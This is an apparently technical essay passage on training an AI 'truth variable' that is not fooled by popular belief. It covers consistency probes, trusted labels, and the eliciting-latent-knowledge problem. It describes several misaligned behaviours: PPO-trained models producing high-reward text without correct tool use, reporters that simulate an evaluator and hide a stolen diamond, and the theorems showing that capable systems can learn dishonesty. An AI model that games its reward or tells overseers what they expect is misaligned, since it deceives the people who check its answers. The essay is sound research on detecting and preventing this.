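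Hu and colleagues compared this with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method for maximizing reward. They used GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, and gave it a calculator that handled two numbers at a time. The training problems contained three or four numbers.

| Method | Correct with 3 numbers | Correct with 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 30.6% | 5.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 12.8% |
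| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2% | 40.7% |

Training with PPO produced high-reward texts that didn't use the calculator correctly. Matching the whole distribution made the GFlowNet less vulnerable to flaws in the reward. *Proof Flow* (2024) later used the same kind of training to sample formal proofs.

A GFlowNet is still trained as if its reward were correct on average. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves inference but not the language model's knowledge, so it doesn't address hallucination or poor calibration. If a language model assigns a high probability to "celery causes migraine" because many people write it, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would reproduce that probability.

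### Errors that remain

#### The amortization gap

One network has to answer every query, so it may do worse than a separate calculation for each. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, call this extra error the *amortization gap*. They distinguish it from the *approximation gap*, the error that remains even with the best distribution of the permitted form for each query.

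| Pictures | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Small photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The amortization gap was largest on the hardest data. A larger inference network reduced it from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on pictures of clothing. But these figures come from the training pictures, and *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an overly flexible inference network can do worse on new data.

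Suppose half the sources of claims are right 95% of the time and half are right 65% of the time. A network too small to tell them apart would output 0.8 for both, which is too high for the less reliable sources and too low for the more reliable ones. It would lose an average of 0.08 nats per claim.

#### Real text unlike the samples

Sleep-phase training makes the inference network q accurate on texts that the world model generates. If the world model never generates word-for-word copies, q is never trained on a hundred identical pages, and its output for such pages from the real Internet could be anything.

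In theory, the problem disappears if the world model comes to match the real data. Le and colleagues found that, in most of their experiments, the mismatch between model and data did more harm than the errors from reweighting, because early samples looked little like the data. The exception was a model of sentence grammar, where the mismatch was smaller and reweighting was extremely difficult.

#### Drifting together

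Cremer and colleagues also found that a generative model adapts to the limitations of its inference network. They approximated the posteriors of two models of handwritten digits with simple bell curves. The approximation gap was 1.43 nats for the model trained with an inference network restricted to such curves, and 24.6 nats for the model trained with a more flexible network. Training with the restricted network had produced posteriors simple enough for that network to represent. Similarly, an inference network that can do little more than copy could lead to a world model in which copying is correct.

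Such drift is easier when the world model and the inference machine share weights, because one update can change both the inference and the model it is supposed to match. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues kept the two separate. In their 2026 design, the Predictor both judges whether latent statements are true and predicts records from them, so the same weights would produce the probability of T given A and the probability of A given T. Both probabilities could move towards copying while remaining consistent with each other.

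Keeping a fixed copy of the world model while the inference network trains would help. Hu and colleagues did this by calculating rewards with the original language model. In a further step, they trained the language model on reasoning sampled from the GFlowNet, which exposes the model to the sampler's errors. On a task of separating facts from opinions in film reviews, this step raised accuracy from 71.4% to 75.2% with 10 labelled examples, but lowered it from 81.1% to 78.7% with 20.

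### A truth variable for each step of reasoning

*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, from the Quebec AI institute Mila and collaborators that include Bengio, puts several of these ideas into practice. Given a question x, reasoning steps z and the correct answer y\*, it scores a list v of true-or-false labels for the steps by

R(v) = P(v | x, z) × P(y\* | x, z, v).

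A language model supplies both probabilities. With N steps there are 2<sup>N</sup> possible lists of labels, so the method searches instead of trying them all. It starts by choosing the labels one at a time, then repeatedly proposes to flip a randomly chosen label. It always accepts a flip that raises the score, and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, which helps it escape local optima.

The researchers tested this on reasoning with deliberately inserted errors, using four language models with three to eight billion weights. On logic puzzles about invented creatures, the search labelled 91% to 96% of steps correctly. Asking the same models directly, with the correct answer supplied, gave best results of 54% to 69%. The gain was smaller on school mathematics, where the search labelled 61% to 75% of steps correctly, compared with 57% to 70% for the best direct results.

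They then trained a network on labels from 5,000 searches, without showing it the answers. On new puzzles, the larger of two networks labelled about 96% of steps correctly. Reversing the steps it marked as false raised the share of correct final answers from 54% to 87% on the shorter puzzles and from 52% to 81% on the longest.

This is good evidence that a network can learn to infer truth without labels for individual steps. The method depends on correct final answers because P(v | x, z) is the language model's judgement of the steps, and P(y\* | x, z, v) corrects that judgement when the labels affect the answer. If a popular misconception appears in a step that doesn't affect the answer, nothing corrects the language model's judgement of it. Puzzles about invented creatures contain no popular misconceptions, so they can't show whether the labels would follow popular belief rather than truth.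 Most of the tests also used artificial errors, and the researchers acknowledge that performance can depend on the kind of error.

### What LawZero requires and assumes

Bengio and colleagues don't choose any of these methods for the Predictor. Requirement 3.34 is that the training objective reach zero only when Q equals P<sub>n</sub> on every query, but they give no formula for such an objective. As an early implementation, they cite 2022 work by Deleu and colleagues that used GFlowNets to infer the structure of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show which variables depend on which others.

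The objectives above train the network to match the posterior of whichever world model supplies the samples or rewards. P<sub>n</sub> instead averages over all possible world models, weighted by the prior and by how well each explains the records. In principle, a builder could draw many world models from the prior, generate a complete set of records from each, and train a network to infer T from the whole set. A fixed prior would also prevent the world model from drifting with the network. This procedure is practical for an artificial world with a few dozen claims, but not for all human text.

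An objective with the right minimum is useful only if training gets close to that minimum. Assumption 4.13 is that it does. As training continues, the share of users' queries on which Q differs from P<sub>n</sub> by more than a tolerance δ<sub>t</sub> falls to zero, and so does the tolerance. Bengio and colleagues use this assumption to prove that unjustified confidence becomes vanishingly rare. The proof takes only a few lines because the assumption already contains most of what it needs. They leave efficient approximation of the posterior, with calibrated uncertainty, to future work.

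The assumption also gives no rate of convergence. If informed opinion is close to P<sub>n</sub> on 98% of queries, a network that tracks opinion already meets the tolerance on those. The remaining 2% would include the questions on which the evidence contradicts the experts, and the proposal gives no estimate of how much more training the network would need to meet the tolerance on them.

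## Logical consistency as a constraint on the truth variable

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a model of the whole world, so the Predictor's answers can't be compared with it directly. But every exact posterior obeys the laws of probability, and a builder can check whether the answers do too without knowing which claims are true. Bengio and colleagues describe their training process as removing "epistemic inconsistencies". They expect that if the latent statements in an explanation don't support its conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent and the training objective will penalize them.

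Contradictory claims can't all be true, even when the records of who made them are all accurate. If Ann says that celery causes migraine and Bob says that it does not, the probabilities of their claims must add up to 1. A truth variable that copies assertions breaks this rule whenever sources disagree.

### What consistency costs a copying network

Suppose a copying network gives a probability of 0.95 to any claim that some source has asserted and 0.01 to any other claim.

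| Rule | Claims | Copying network | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Celery causes migraine"; "Celery does not cause migraine" | 0.95; 0.95 | The two add up to 1 |
| Entailment | "Celery causes migraine"; "Some vegetable causes migraine" | 0.95; 0.01 | The second is at least 0.95 |
| Conjunction | "Gallium melts at about 30 °C"; "The human body is at about 37 °C"; both together | 0.95; 0.95; 0.01 | The third is between 0.90 and 0.95 |

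The lower limit in the last row is 0.90 because each claim has a 0.05 chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false can't exceed 0.10.

The negation rule catches copying only when somebody has denied the claim. The other two rules can catch it even when nobody disagrees, because people don't state most of the consequences of what they say.

Training could penalize the squared violation, which for negation is (P(X) + P(not-X) − 1)², or 0.81 in the first row. Reducing this penalty lowers both probabilities equally until each is 0.5. But if Ann and Bob are equally reliable, their reports cancel out and the sound answer is the prior, 0.1 for Ann's claim and 0.9 for Bob's. Both answers satisfy the negation rule, as does any pair that adds up to 1. The network could also satisfy the entailment rule by raising the probability of "Some vegetable causes migraine" to 0.95, but it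 would then be copying Ann's claim and everything that follows from it.

A network can also track opinion without breaking any of these rules, if the probability it gives each claim is the share of people who accept it. When 60 people out of 100 accept X and the other 40 reject it, X gets 0.6 and its negation gets 0.4. If each person is consistent, everyone who accepts X also accepts whatever follows from it, so the consequence gets a probability at least as high as X. In general, an average of consistent sets of beliefs obeys the laws of probability. Such a network breaks the rules only where individuals contradict themselves, as many do about the Great Wall and the Moon.

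### Consistent sets of false claims

Twenty unrelated claims and their negations make 40 statements, which can be marked true or false in 2<sup>40</sup>, or about a trillion, ways. Requiring each claim and its negation to have opposite truth values leaves 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, of which only one is right. Entailments would remove more if the claims were related, but logic alone can't rule out a set of claims that could all have been true together.

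A consistent fictional world is such a set. "A wardrobe in England leads to Narnia" agrees with everything else in the Narnia books. It conflicts with physics, but the laws of probability don't determine which of the two to reject.

One person's beliefs can also be consistent and false. Newton's law of gravity doesn't fit a flat Earth, because people far from the centre of a disc would feel a sideways pull. The Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s² explains why apples fall without Newton's law. Adding this second false claim makes the belief in a flat Earth more consistent with everyday experience.

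Philosophers call this problem the isolation objection to coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. Beliefs can fit together perfectly yet have no connection with the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* notes that many authors nevertheless treat coherence as an indication of truth.

### Searching a model's activations for consistency

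In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to use consistency to find truth inside language models. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), examines a model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. They expected few features other than truth to be consistent under negation.

CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average activations of all the "yes" statements from each of them, and does the same for the "no" statements, so that the answer word itself has less influence. A *probe*, here a small classifier, then converts the activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the two statements are true. Training minimizes

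[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term enforces the negation rule. A probe that always answered 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term rewards confidence.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten data sets, including film reviews, news topics and reading comprehension. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on it went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations therefore contained information about the right answers that the model's output did not reflect.

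The confidence term would harm a truth variable that should express doubt. After one health writer says that celery causes migraine, the sound posterior is 0.25. Assigning 0.25 to the claim and 0.75 to its negation gives a loss of 0.0625, while the overconfident pair 0.99 and 0.01 gives a loss of 0.0001.

The loss also can't determine which of a consistent probe's two groups of statements is true, because reversing all the probe's answers leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored both versions and reported the better one, but they noted that conjunctions could identify the true group. If we join one statement from each group with "and", the result must be false, because one of its parts is. The group that contains such conjunctions is therefore the false one. Unlike the method that uses three independent sources, this one doesn't need to assume that one source does better than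 chance, but it does require the network to use "and" in its ordinary sense.

### Finding a character's opinion instead

Farquhar and colleagues prove that arbitrary features can minimize this loss. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero. This shows only that such probes can exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested which probes training produces.

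They used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

Next, they replaced the random words with a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes might only have detected whether Alice's word matched the word in the answer.

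This explanation does not apply to a further experiment, in which Alice gives no opinion on the text being classified. The task was to identify a text's topic. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, when she gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. Two other unsupervised methods mostly still gave the correct topic.

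Farquhar and colleagues doubt that more consistency rules would solve the problem, because a feature that represents somebody's beliefs can also satisfy those rules. They expect language models to contain many such features, since the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people help predict Internet text. If the truth variable picked up one of these features, it would track what that group or person believes instead of what is true.

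*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features by grouping similar pairs of activations and normalizing each group separately. That may remove "Banana", but the most prominent remaining feature isn't necessarily truth.

### Labels that predict one another

Truth may also connect unrelated questions. If a model has seen which of several solutions are correct, it should be better at judging the next one. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, *internal coherence maximization*, looks for a set of labels y for examples x with a high score,

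α × Σ<sub>i</sub> log P(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions.

Each probability comes from a pretrained language model that is given the other examples with their labels. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or changes one label at a time and fixes any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and some that lower it.

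They then trained Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on correct labels.

| Task | Trained on correct labels | Trained on coherent labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA, a test built on common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |

Most of this success came from mutual prediction. Removing the logical rule made the TruthfulQA results only moderately worse. The rule was essential when the task was to choose the more helpful of two answers, because without it the search nearly always gave every example the same label.

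The TruthfulQA result shows that a set of labels can be coherent without repeating popular errors. But this test, like the Great Wall claim, can't distinguish truth from informed opinion.

Another comparison suggests that the method recovers the model's own concept of a correct answer. The method's labels worked better as prompt examples than equally accurate labels with random errors, which Wen and colleagues attribute to a closer match with the model's understanding. They also tested the method on a task that defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no prior basis for ranking poems that way, and the method did no better than chance.

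Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain the role of the pretrained model in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability,

χ = log₂ P(y₁) + log₂ P(y₂ | y₁) + log₂ P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

The negative of this quantity is the number of bits needed to describe the answers, so the most coherent set of answers is the one with the shortest description. The search uses no labels, but the probabilities come from a model already trained on a large amount of text.

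Suppose a model trained on medical writing up to 1980 is asked what causes most ulcers and whether antibiotics cure them. It might give "acid" and "no" a joint probability of 0.70, and "a bacterium" and "yes" a joint probability of 0.05. Both pairs are consistent, but the first has a coherence of −0.5 bits and the second −4.3 bits, so the search would choose the first pair, which is false.

Qiu and colleagues also found evidence in favour of coherence. They used a small model to evaluate honest and deceptive solutions to mathematics problems, all written by GPT-5. The small model assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions individually, but the honest solutions were better at predicting one another. For the deceptive solutions, GPT-5 was told to be incorrect but convincing, not to follow a single false rule, so the finding resembles Krestnikov's result that random errors are easier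 to filter out than coherent ones.

Pushing coherence too far can also reduce accuracy. Early runs of Qiu and colleagues' search sometimes settled on a narrow set of answers, which they attribute to high coherence combined with poor performance. They made the search more stable by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original distribution.

### Tests where truth is not the most prominent feature

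Most tests of these methods use data in which no feature is more prominent than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) introduces harder tests. It compares CCS and other probes with a method that repeatedly labels examples, guided by its own earlier labels. The paper doesn't test internal coherence maximization directly, but previous work had found this method about as accurate.

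When school mathematics problems included a statement that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

They also used political statements that the website PolitiFact had checked. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. Even when they asked the model which statements were correct, nearly every method's answers matched political leaning better than correctness. The exception was a method that combined many probes, but it didn't reliably solve the other tests.

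Another test mixed mathematics with political value judgements. A good method should give the value judgements intermediate scores, but no method without correct labels for the task was much more confident about the mathematics than about the politics. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the study, Canavan and colleagues report that the self-labelling method ended up marking all politically liberal answers as correct. Those labels were easy to predict from one another, but they represented a political outlook rather than facts.

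Failures like these could go unnoticed in use, because people want unsupervised methods mainly for questions whose answers they can't check. *JevBench* (2026) tests whether models' probabilities are coherent, using rules that don't refer to a correct answer. It therefore reports accuracy separately.

### When agreement between witnesses is evidence

Philosophers have similarly asked whether several pieces of testimony are more likely to be true because they fit together. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that fitting together can't by itself make reports more likely to be true. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* explains that Lewis required each report to have some credibility of its own.

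Suppose there are 100 suspects, all equally likely to be guilty. Each witness names the culprit with probability 0.1 and otherwise picks one of the other 99 at random. If one witness names Smith, the probability that Smith is guilty rises from 0.01 to 0.10. A second independent witness who also names Smith raises it to 0.55, and a third raises it to 0.93. If the witnesses are only guessing, the probability stays at 0.01, and if the second and third copied the first, it stays at 0.10.

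Agreement between poor witnesses can be strong evidence if they are independent and slightly credible. But Bovens and Hartmann (2005), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, proved that no ranking of sets of reports by coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set is more likely to be true, even when other factors are equal.

In their model, independent sources each report a different claim. Let c<sub>k</sub> be the prior probability that exactly k of three claims are false, and let x = b/a, the rate at which sources assert false claims divided by the rate at which they assert true ones. The probability that all three reports are true is

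c₀ / (c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + c₃x³).

The two sets below have the same prior probability of being entirely true.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that no claim is false | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exactly one is false | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Exactly two are false | 0 | 0.80 |
| All three are false | 0.65 | 0 |
| Probability that all are true, reliable sources (x = 0.05) | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Probability that all are true, unreliable sources (x = 0.5) | 0.18 | 0.15 |

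We should be more confident in Set 2 when the sources are reliable and in Set 1 when they are unreliable. But coherence is supposed to depend only on the claims and their prior probabilities, not on who reported them. So whichever set we call more coherent will be less likely to be true than the other at some level of source reliability.

Erik Olsson reached a similar conclusion in the 2005 book *Against Coherence*. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Olsson's proof assumes that the sources are independent and that each is better than chance. It also assumes that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the reported claims and their combinations, and that the comparison holds fixed all factors independent of coherence.

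These proofs rule out a guarantee, but coherence can still be useful evidence. *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification* (Angere, 2007) showed that several proposed measures of coherence are fallible indicators of probability.

The conditions are harder to meet inside a trained network. Its answers about different claims come from the same weights and the same training text, so they are not independent. If training has penalized inconsistency, the answers will agree whether or not they are true. Agreement between the original records can be better evidence, but only if the records don't all derive from the same belief.

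### Effects on copying, disuse and belief-tracking

Consistency training should work best at discouraging a network from copying many sources, because the sources contradict one another and leave consequences of their claims unstated. It has little effect on a network that copies a single consistent source and accepts everything that follows from its claims.

The consistency penalty can be zero even when the model doesn't use the truth variable, because a variable that stays at a coherent prior, such as 0.30 for a claim and 0.70 for its negation, violates no logical rule. A confidence term like the one in CCS would penalize this, but it would also penalize justified doubt.

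A consistency constraint penalizes a variable that tracks beliefs only where those beliefs contradict each other. Popular beliefs often do, but specialists spend much of their time removing contradictions from their theories. The penalty is therefore probably smallest for a variable that tracks expert opinion, even where the experts are wrong.

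## Measurements and verified facts as an anchor for truth

A specialist theory can be logically consistent and still be false, so someone has to check some of its claims against the world. Sensor readings, program outputs, computer-checked proofs and photographs make this possible. They can supply P(T | B), the probability that a claim is true given what the community believes. Text does not determine this probability when the facts affect what people write only through shared belief.

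### Estimating how often shared belief is right

Suppose a survey shows which health claims most people believe. Researchers test 200 of these claims and find that 180 are true, so

P(T = 1 | B = 1) ≈ 180/200 = 0.9,

give or take about 0.04. In the earlier comparison of two worlds, this probability was 0.95 in one and 0.5 in the other, yet both worlds produced the same text. A few tests are enough to tell them apart. If 9 out of 10 tested claims are true, the odds favour the first world by 32 to 1. Without tests, a claim that three writers asserted had a posterior of 0.72. With the estimate from all 200 tests, the posterior for such a claim is about 0.9. The researchers would need a second sample to cover claims that people reject.

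A world model can also use measurements to test a claim, even when the shared belief about it is wrong. For example, measurements of eyesight, distance and the wall's width are enough to reject the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. This works only if known mechanisms connect the measured quantities to the claim. Measuring every compound in celery would not by itself show whether eating it causes migraine.

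Some records also prove less than they seem to. Running a program shows its output for one input, not that it works for every input. A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but somebody still has to judge whether that statement means the same as the English one. A photograph records a scene, but a person usually writes its caption.

### When the measured claims are the easy ones

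To use the figure of 0.9 for claims that nobody has tested, we have to assume that tested and untested beliefs are equally likely to be true:

P(T = 1 | B = 1, tested) = P(T = 1 | B = 1, untested).

Choosing the 200 claims at random would justify this assumption, but researchers usually choose claims that they know how to test.

Suppose people believe 10,000 claims about health. Of these, 2,000 are easy to test, and people are right about 90% of them, partly because anyone who doubted one could check it. The other 8,000 are hard to test, and people are right about only 60% of them. If the 200 tested claims are all easy, the estimate is still 0.9. At that rate, 800 of the hard claims would be false, but 3,200 are. Testing all 2,000 easy claims would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

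Without the assumption, we can conclude from the 200 tests only that between 1.8% and 99.8% of the claims on the whole list are true, because nobody tested the other 9,800.

Testing a random sample of 50 hard claims would expose the error, because about 30 would be true, which would be extremely unlikely if the rate were 0.9. But testing those 50 could take more work than the first 200 tests, and for some claims, such as one about a medieval king's motives, no test exists. The bias can also go the other way, because researchers have more reason to test beliefs they doubt.

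### A few trusted labels among many noisy ones

Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem when they trust a few of their labels but many others may be wrong. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, used the trusted labels to estimate how the others go wrong. Earlier methods such as the crowd layer had to learn the annotators' error rates and the true labels together, and many combinations of the two fit the data equally well. With trusted labels, the error rates can be determined without having to infer the true labels at the same time.

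Their method, *gold loss correction*, begins by training a network to predict the noisy labels. For claims, this network would predict how often writers assert each one. Suppose its average prediction is 0.6 on trusted claims known to be true and 0.2 on those known to be false. These are estimates of a and b, the rates at which writers assert true and false claims. A second network then outputs t, the probability that a claim is true, and training compares

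0.6t + 0.2(1 − t)

with what writers assert. If they assert a certain kind of claim half the time, the best fit is t = 0.75. On the trusted claims, the second network trains directly on the correct labels.

Hendrycks and colleagues corrupted the labels on pictures and text at eleven strengths, from no corruption to complete corruption. In the version shown here, corrupted labels in each class were changed to one particular other class, and 5% of the labels were trusted.

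| Task | Error using trusted labels only | Error using all labels, uncorrected | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 37.6% | 50.1% | 3.4% |
| Small photographs in ten classes | 39.6% | 53.3% | 6.6% |
| Film reviews | 36.9% | 49.2% | 25.2% |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 35.9% | 56.2% | 15.8% |

The figures are averages over the eleven strengths. The correction works so well because systematically wrong labels still carry information, and a source that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right if we know which it is.

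The method makes two assumptions that are hard to meet for claims. It assumes that the trusted examples come from the same distribution as the rest, which is false if the trusted examples are the easy ones. It also assumes that the same error rates apply to every example in a class. If writers assert the Great Wall claim 80% of the time, no value of t fits exactly and the closest is t = 1, so the correction would mark a popular misconception as certainly true.

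*Distilling Effective Supervision from Severe Label Noise* (2019) relaxes the second assumption by using the trusted set to estimate a separate weight and label for each noisy example. The paper describes small trusted sets as inexpensive to obtain, which is true for pictures that anyone can label but not for claims that experts get wrong, because labeling those correctly requires a measurement.

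Canavan and colleagues tested whether trusted labels on easy statements help a language model judge harder ones, and found that they helped on some subjects but not others. They trained a probe on correctly labelled comparisons of numbers. On the political statements described earlier, the probe followed political leaning, as most of the other methods did. It did better at telling safe computer commands from malicious ones, even though it hadn't trained on any commands. It ranked the safe command above the malicious one in 87% of pairs with a model of 70 billion weights, and in 67% with a model of 8 billion. Combining the easy labels with a consistency objective helped on some tests but not reliably.

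### Whether images correct errors learned from text

Photographs are among the most plentiful non-textual evidence. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, could in principle use pictures to correct what it has taken from text. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have often found that the text overrides the pictures instead.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes tests with altered versions of familiar images, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three. The models often miscounted, and adding the name "Adidas" to the picture lowered their accuracy by a further 2 to 6 percentage points. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) similarly reports that, in all five models studied, the more strongly language alone suggested an answer, the less likely the model was to describe the picture correctly.

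In these cases the picture contained the right answer, so the failure was in how the models used it. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) gives more direct evidence from nine data sets. When asked about a misleading statement on its own, models could often tell from the picture that it was false, but the same models still followed the statement when they had to make a decision.

Changes to training can make models rely more on pictures. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) attributes the excessive reliance on text to the usual training methods, and proposes two added penalties to reduce it. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) describes a method that concentrates training on the words a picture helps to predict. The method made a model pay more attention to images, but its score on TruthfulQA, a test built on common misconceptions, hardly changed, ending at about 46%. The researchers used this test to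 check that the model's grasp of text had not got worse, not to see whether pictures would correct its misconceptions. Still, the result suggests that better use of images doesn't automatically improve answers to questions asked in words. Some of these questions, such as whether celery causes migraine, can't be answered by looking at a photograph.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if every measured claim is labeled correctly, the model might not learn a variable that means truth. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) contains the best-known argument for this.

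The earlier example of a diamond watched by a camera comes from their work. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a given series of actions. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on scenes simple enough to label with confidence.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's computation that represents the diamond and puts it into words. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. These correspond to the two policies in Christiano's post, honest answering and predicting human answers, and both again fit correct training labels. When a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct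 translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

Better labels help up to a point. For example, a person could secretly tamper with the camera and then label the scene according to what actually happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get such scenes wrong. But a reporter that simulates an ideal viewer, who checks for every trick a human could think of, would match all the labels and still miss a trick that relies on physics nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues argue that ordinary training might still find useful patterns with less computation than any process that explains them to people.

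For the Predictor, measurements that contradict the experts serve the same purpose as the secret tampering. They distinguish a variable that tracks current expert opinion from one that tracks the truth. They wouldn't distinguish the truth from a variable that tracks what experts would conclude after making every measurement they know how to make, but that variable would be a much better substitute for truth, because it would be wrong only where all such measurements mislead.

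Wen and colleagues found that a model had learned to tell which of two blog posts a man had written better than human annotators could. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues' unsupervised method was right about 80% of the time, the same as training on the correct answers. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did not bring out its full ability.

### The 2026 impossibility theorems

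Friedl, Ward and colleagues formalized the argument as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). Ward is also an author of LawZero's 2026 proposal.

They describe training with a causal diagram. Some variables are facts about the environment, D is the system's answer, and U is the reward. An arrow from a variable into D means the system can see that variable when it answers. Their main example is a system that reads weather reports containing temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers also want to ask about sunshine, Y, which nobody measured. The reward can depend only on things the developers observe, so it can't depend directly on Y.

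An answer is *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is the most probable one according to the system's own model of the world. Friedl and colleagues call a system *robustly capable* if it acts optimally under every change in circumstances, such as a move to a hotter country. They prove that under suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable system with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers would then reward honesty, at least on questions the developers can check.

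#### Lemma 1

The lemma concerns a reward U and another goal Ũ. Suppose the same behaviour is best for both in every training situation, but in some other situation every behaviour that is best for Ũ is very poor for U. If the training method may output any system that is optimal in training, it may output one that pursues Ũ.

To prove this, we take a system that always does what is best for Ũ. In training, its behaviour is also best for U, so the method may output it. In the other situation, it performs very poorly on U.

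#### Theorem 5.1

Friedl and colleagues then add an evaluator who gives a reward of 1 when the answer matches the evaluator's best guess. The evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* if, given what the system sees, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the answer most likely to be true. Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable system is dishonest and simulates the evaluator.

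Suppose a reviewer regularly misses one type of bug. A program with signs of this bug has a 0.1 chance of being correct, but the reviewer will approve it with probability 0.9. Answering "correct" earns an average reward of 0.9, and answering "incorrect" earns 0.1. The optimal system therefore answers "correct", although the program is probably broken according to its own model. This gets worse as systems become more capable, because they predict the reviewer better.

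Random mistakes don't have this effect on systems that give a single answer. If the reviewer misjudges a random 10% of programs, the honest answer still earns the higher reward. But the Predictor returns a probability, so if a random 10% of its training labels were wrong, it would learn to give 0.1 to a claim that is certainly false.

Labelling claims as facts because nearly everyone accepts them would include some popular misconceptions. A model of human text could learn these mistakes because it can predict which misconceptions are popular.

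#### Theorem 5.2

Now suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A method that is indifferent between robustly capable systems may still output one that simulates the evaluator (Theorem 5.2). The proof applies Lemma 1 to two goals, "give the true answer" and "match the evaluator", which require the same answers throughout training but different ones wherever the evaluator is wrong.

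The theorem gives no probability for this outcome. It rules out certainty that the system will be honest, but honesty could still be very likely.

### What indifference assumes

Friedl and colleagues call a training method *indifferent* between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may produce either one. A method that rejects weak systems is not indifferent between weak and strong ones, but it can still be indifferent between a strong system that is honest and one that simulates the evaluator.

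The experiments on simplicity bias show that real training methods favour some networks over others that perform equally well. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, the developers would have to know that their method favours honesty. A prior could favour honesty if honest answering were the simpler policy, which researchers dispute.

Access to a system's internal computations could also help distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing the reporter for using information that the predictor computes late. The direct translator could answer as soon as the predictor had computed that the thief took the diamond, while the human simulator would have to wait for the predicted video. But suppose the thief first makes the camera show the diamond permanently. The predictor can then compute that a viewer will believe the diamond is safe before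 it computes whether the theft takes place. A reporter that tracks the viewer's belief could therefore answer sooner than an honest one.

They were more hopeful about limiting the reporter's computing time. The direct translator can reuse what the predictor has worked out, whereas the human simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning. The limit favours honesty only if the training questions require enough difficult reasoning. Alignment Research Center's prize results also include a reward for unpredictable answers, but a human simulator could get around it by randomly picking one of the situations a viewer would consider possible.

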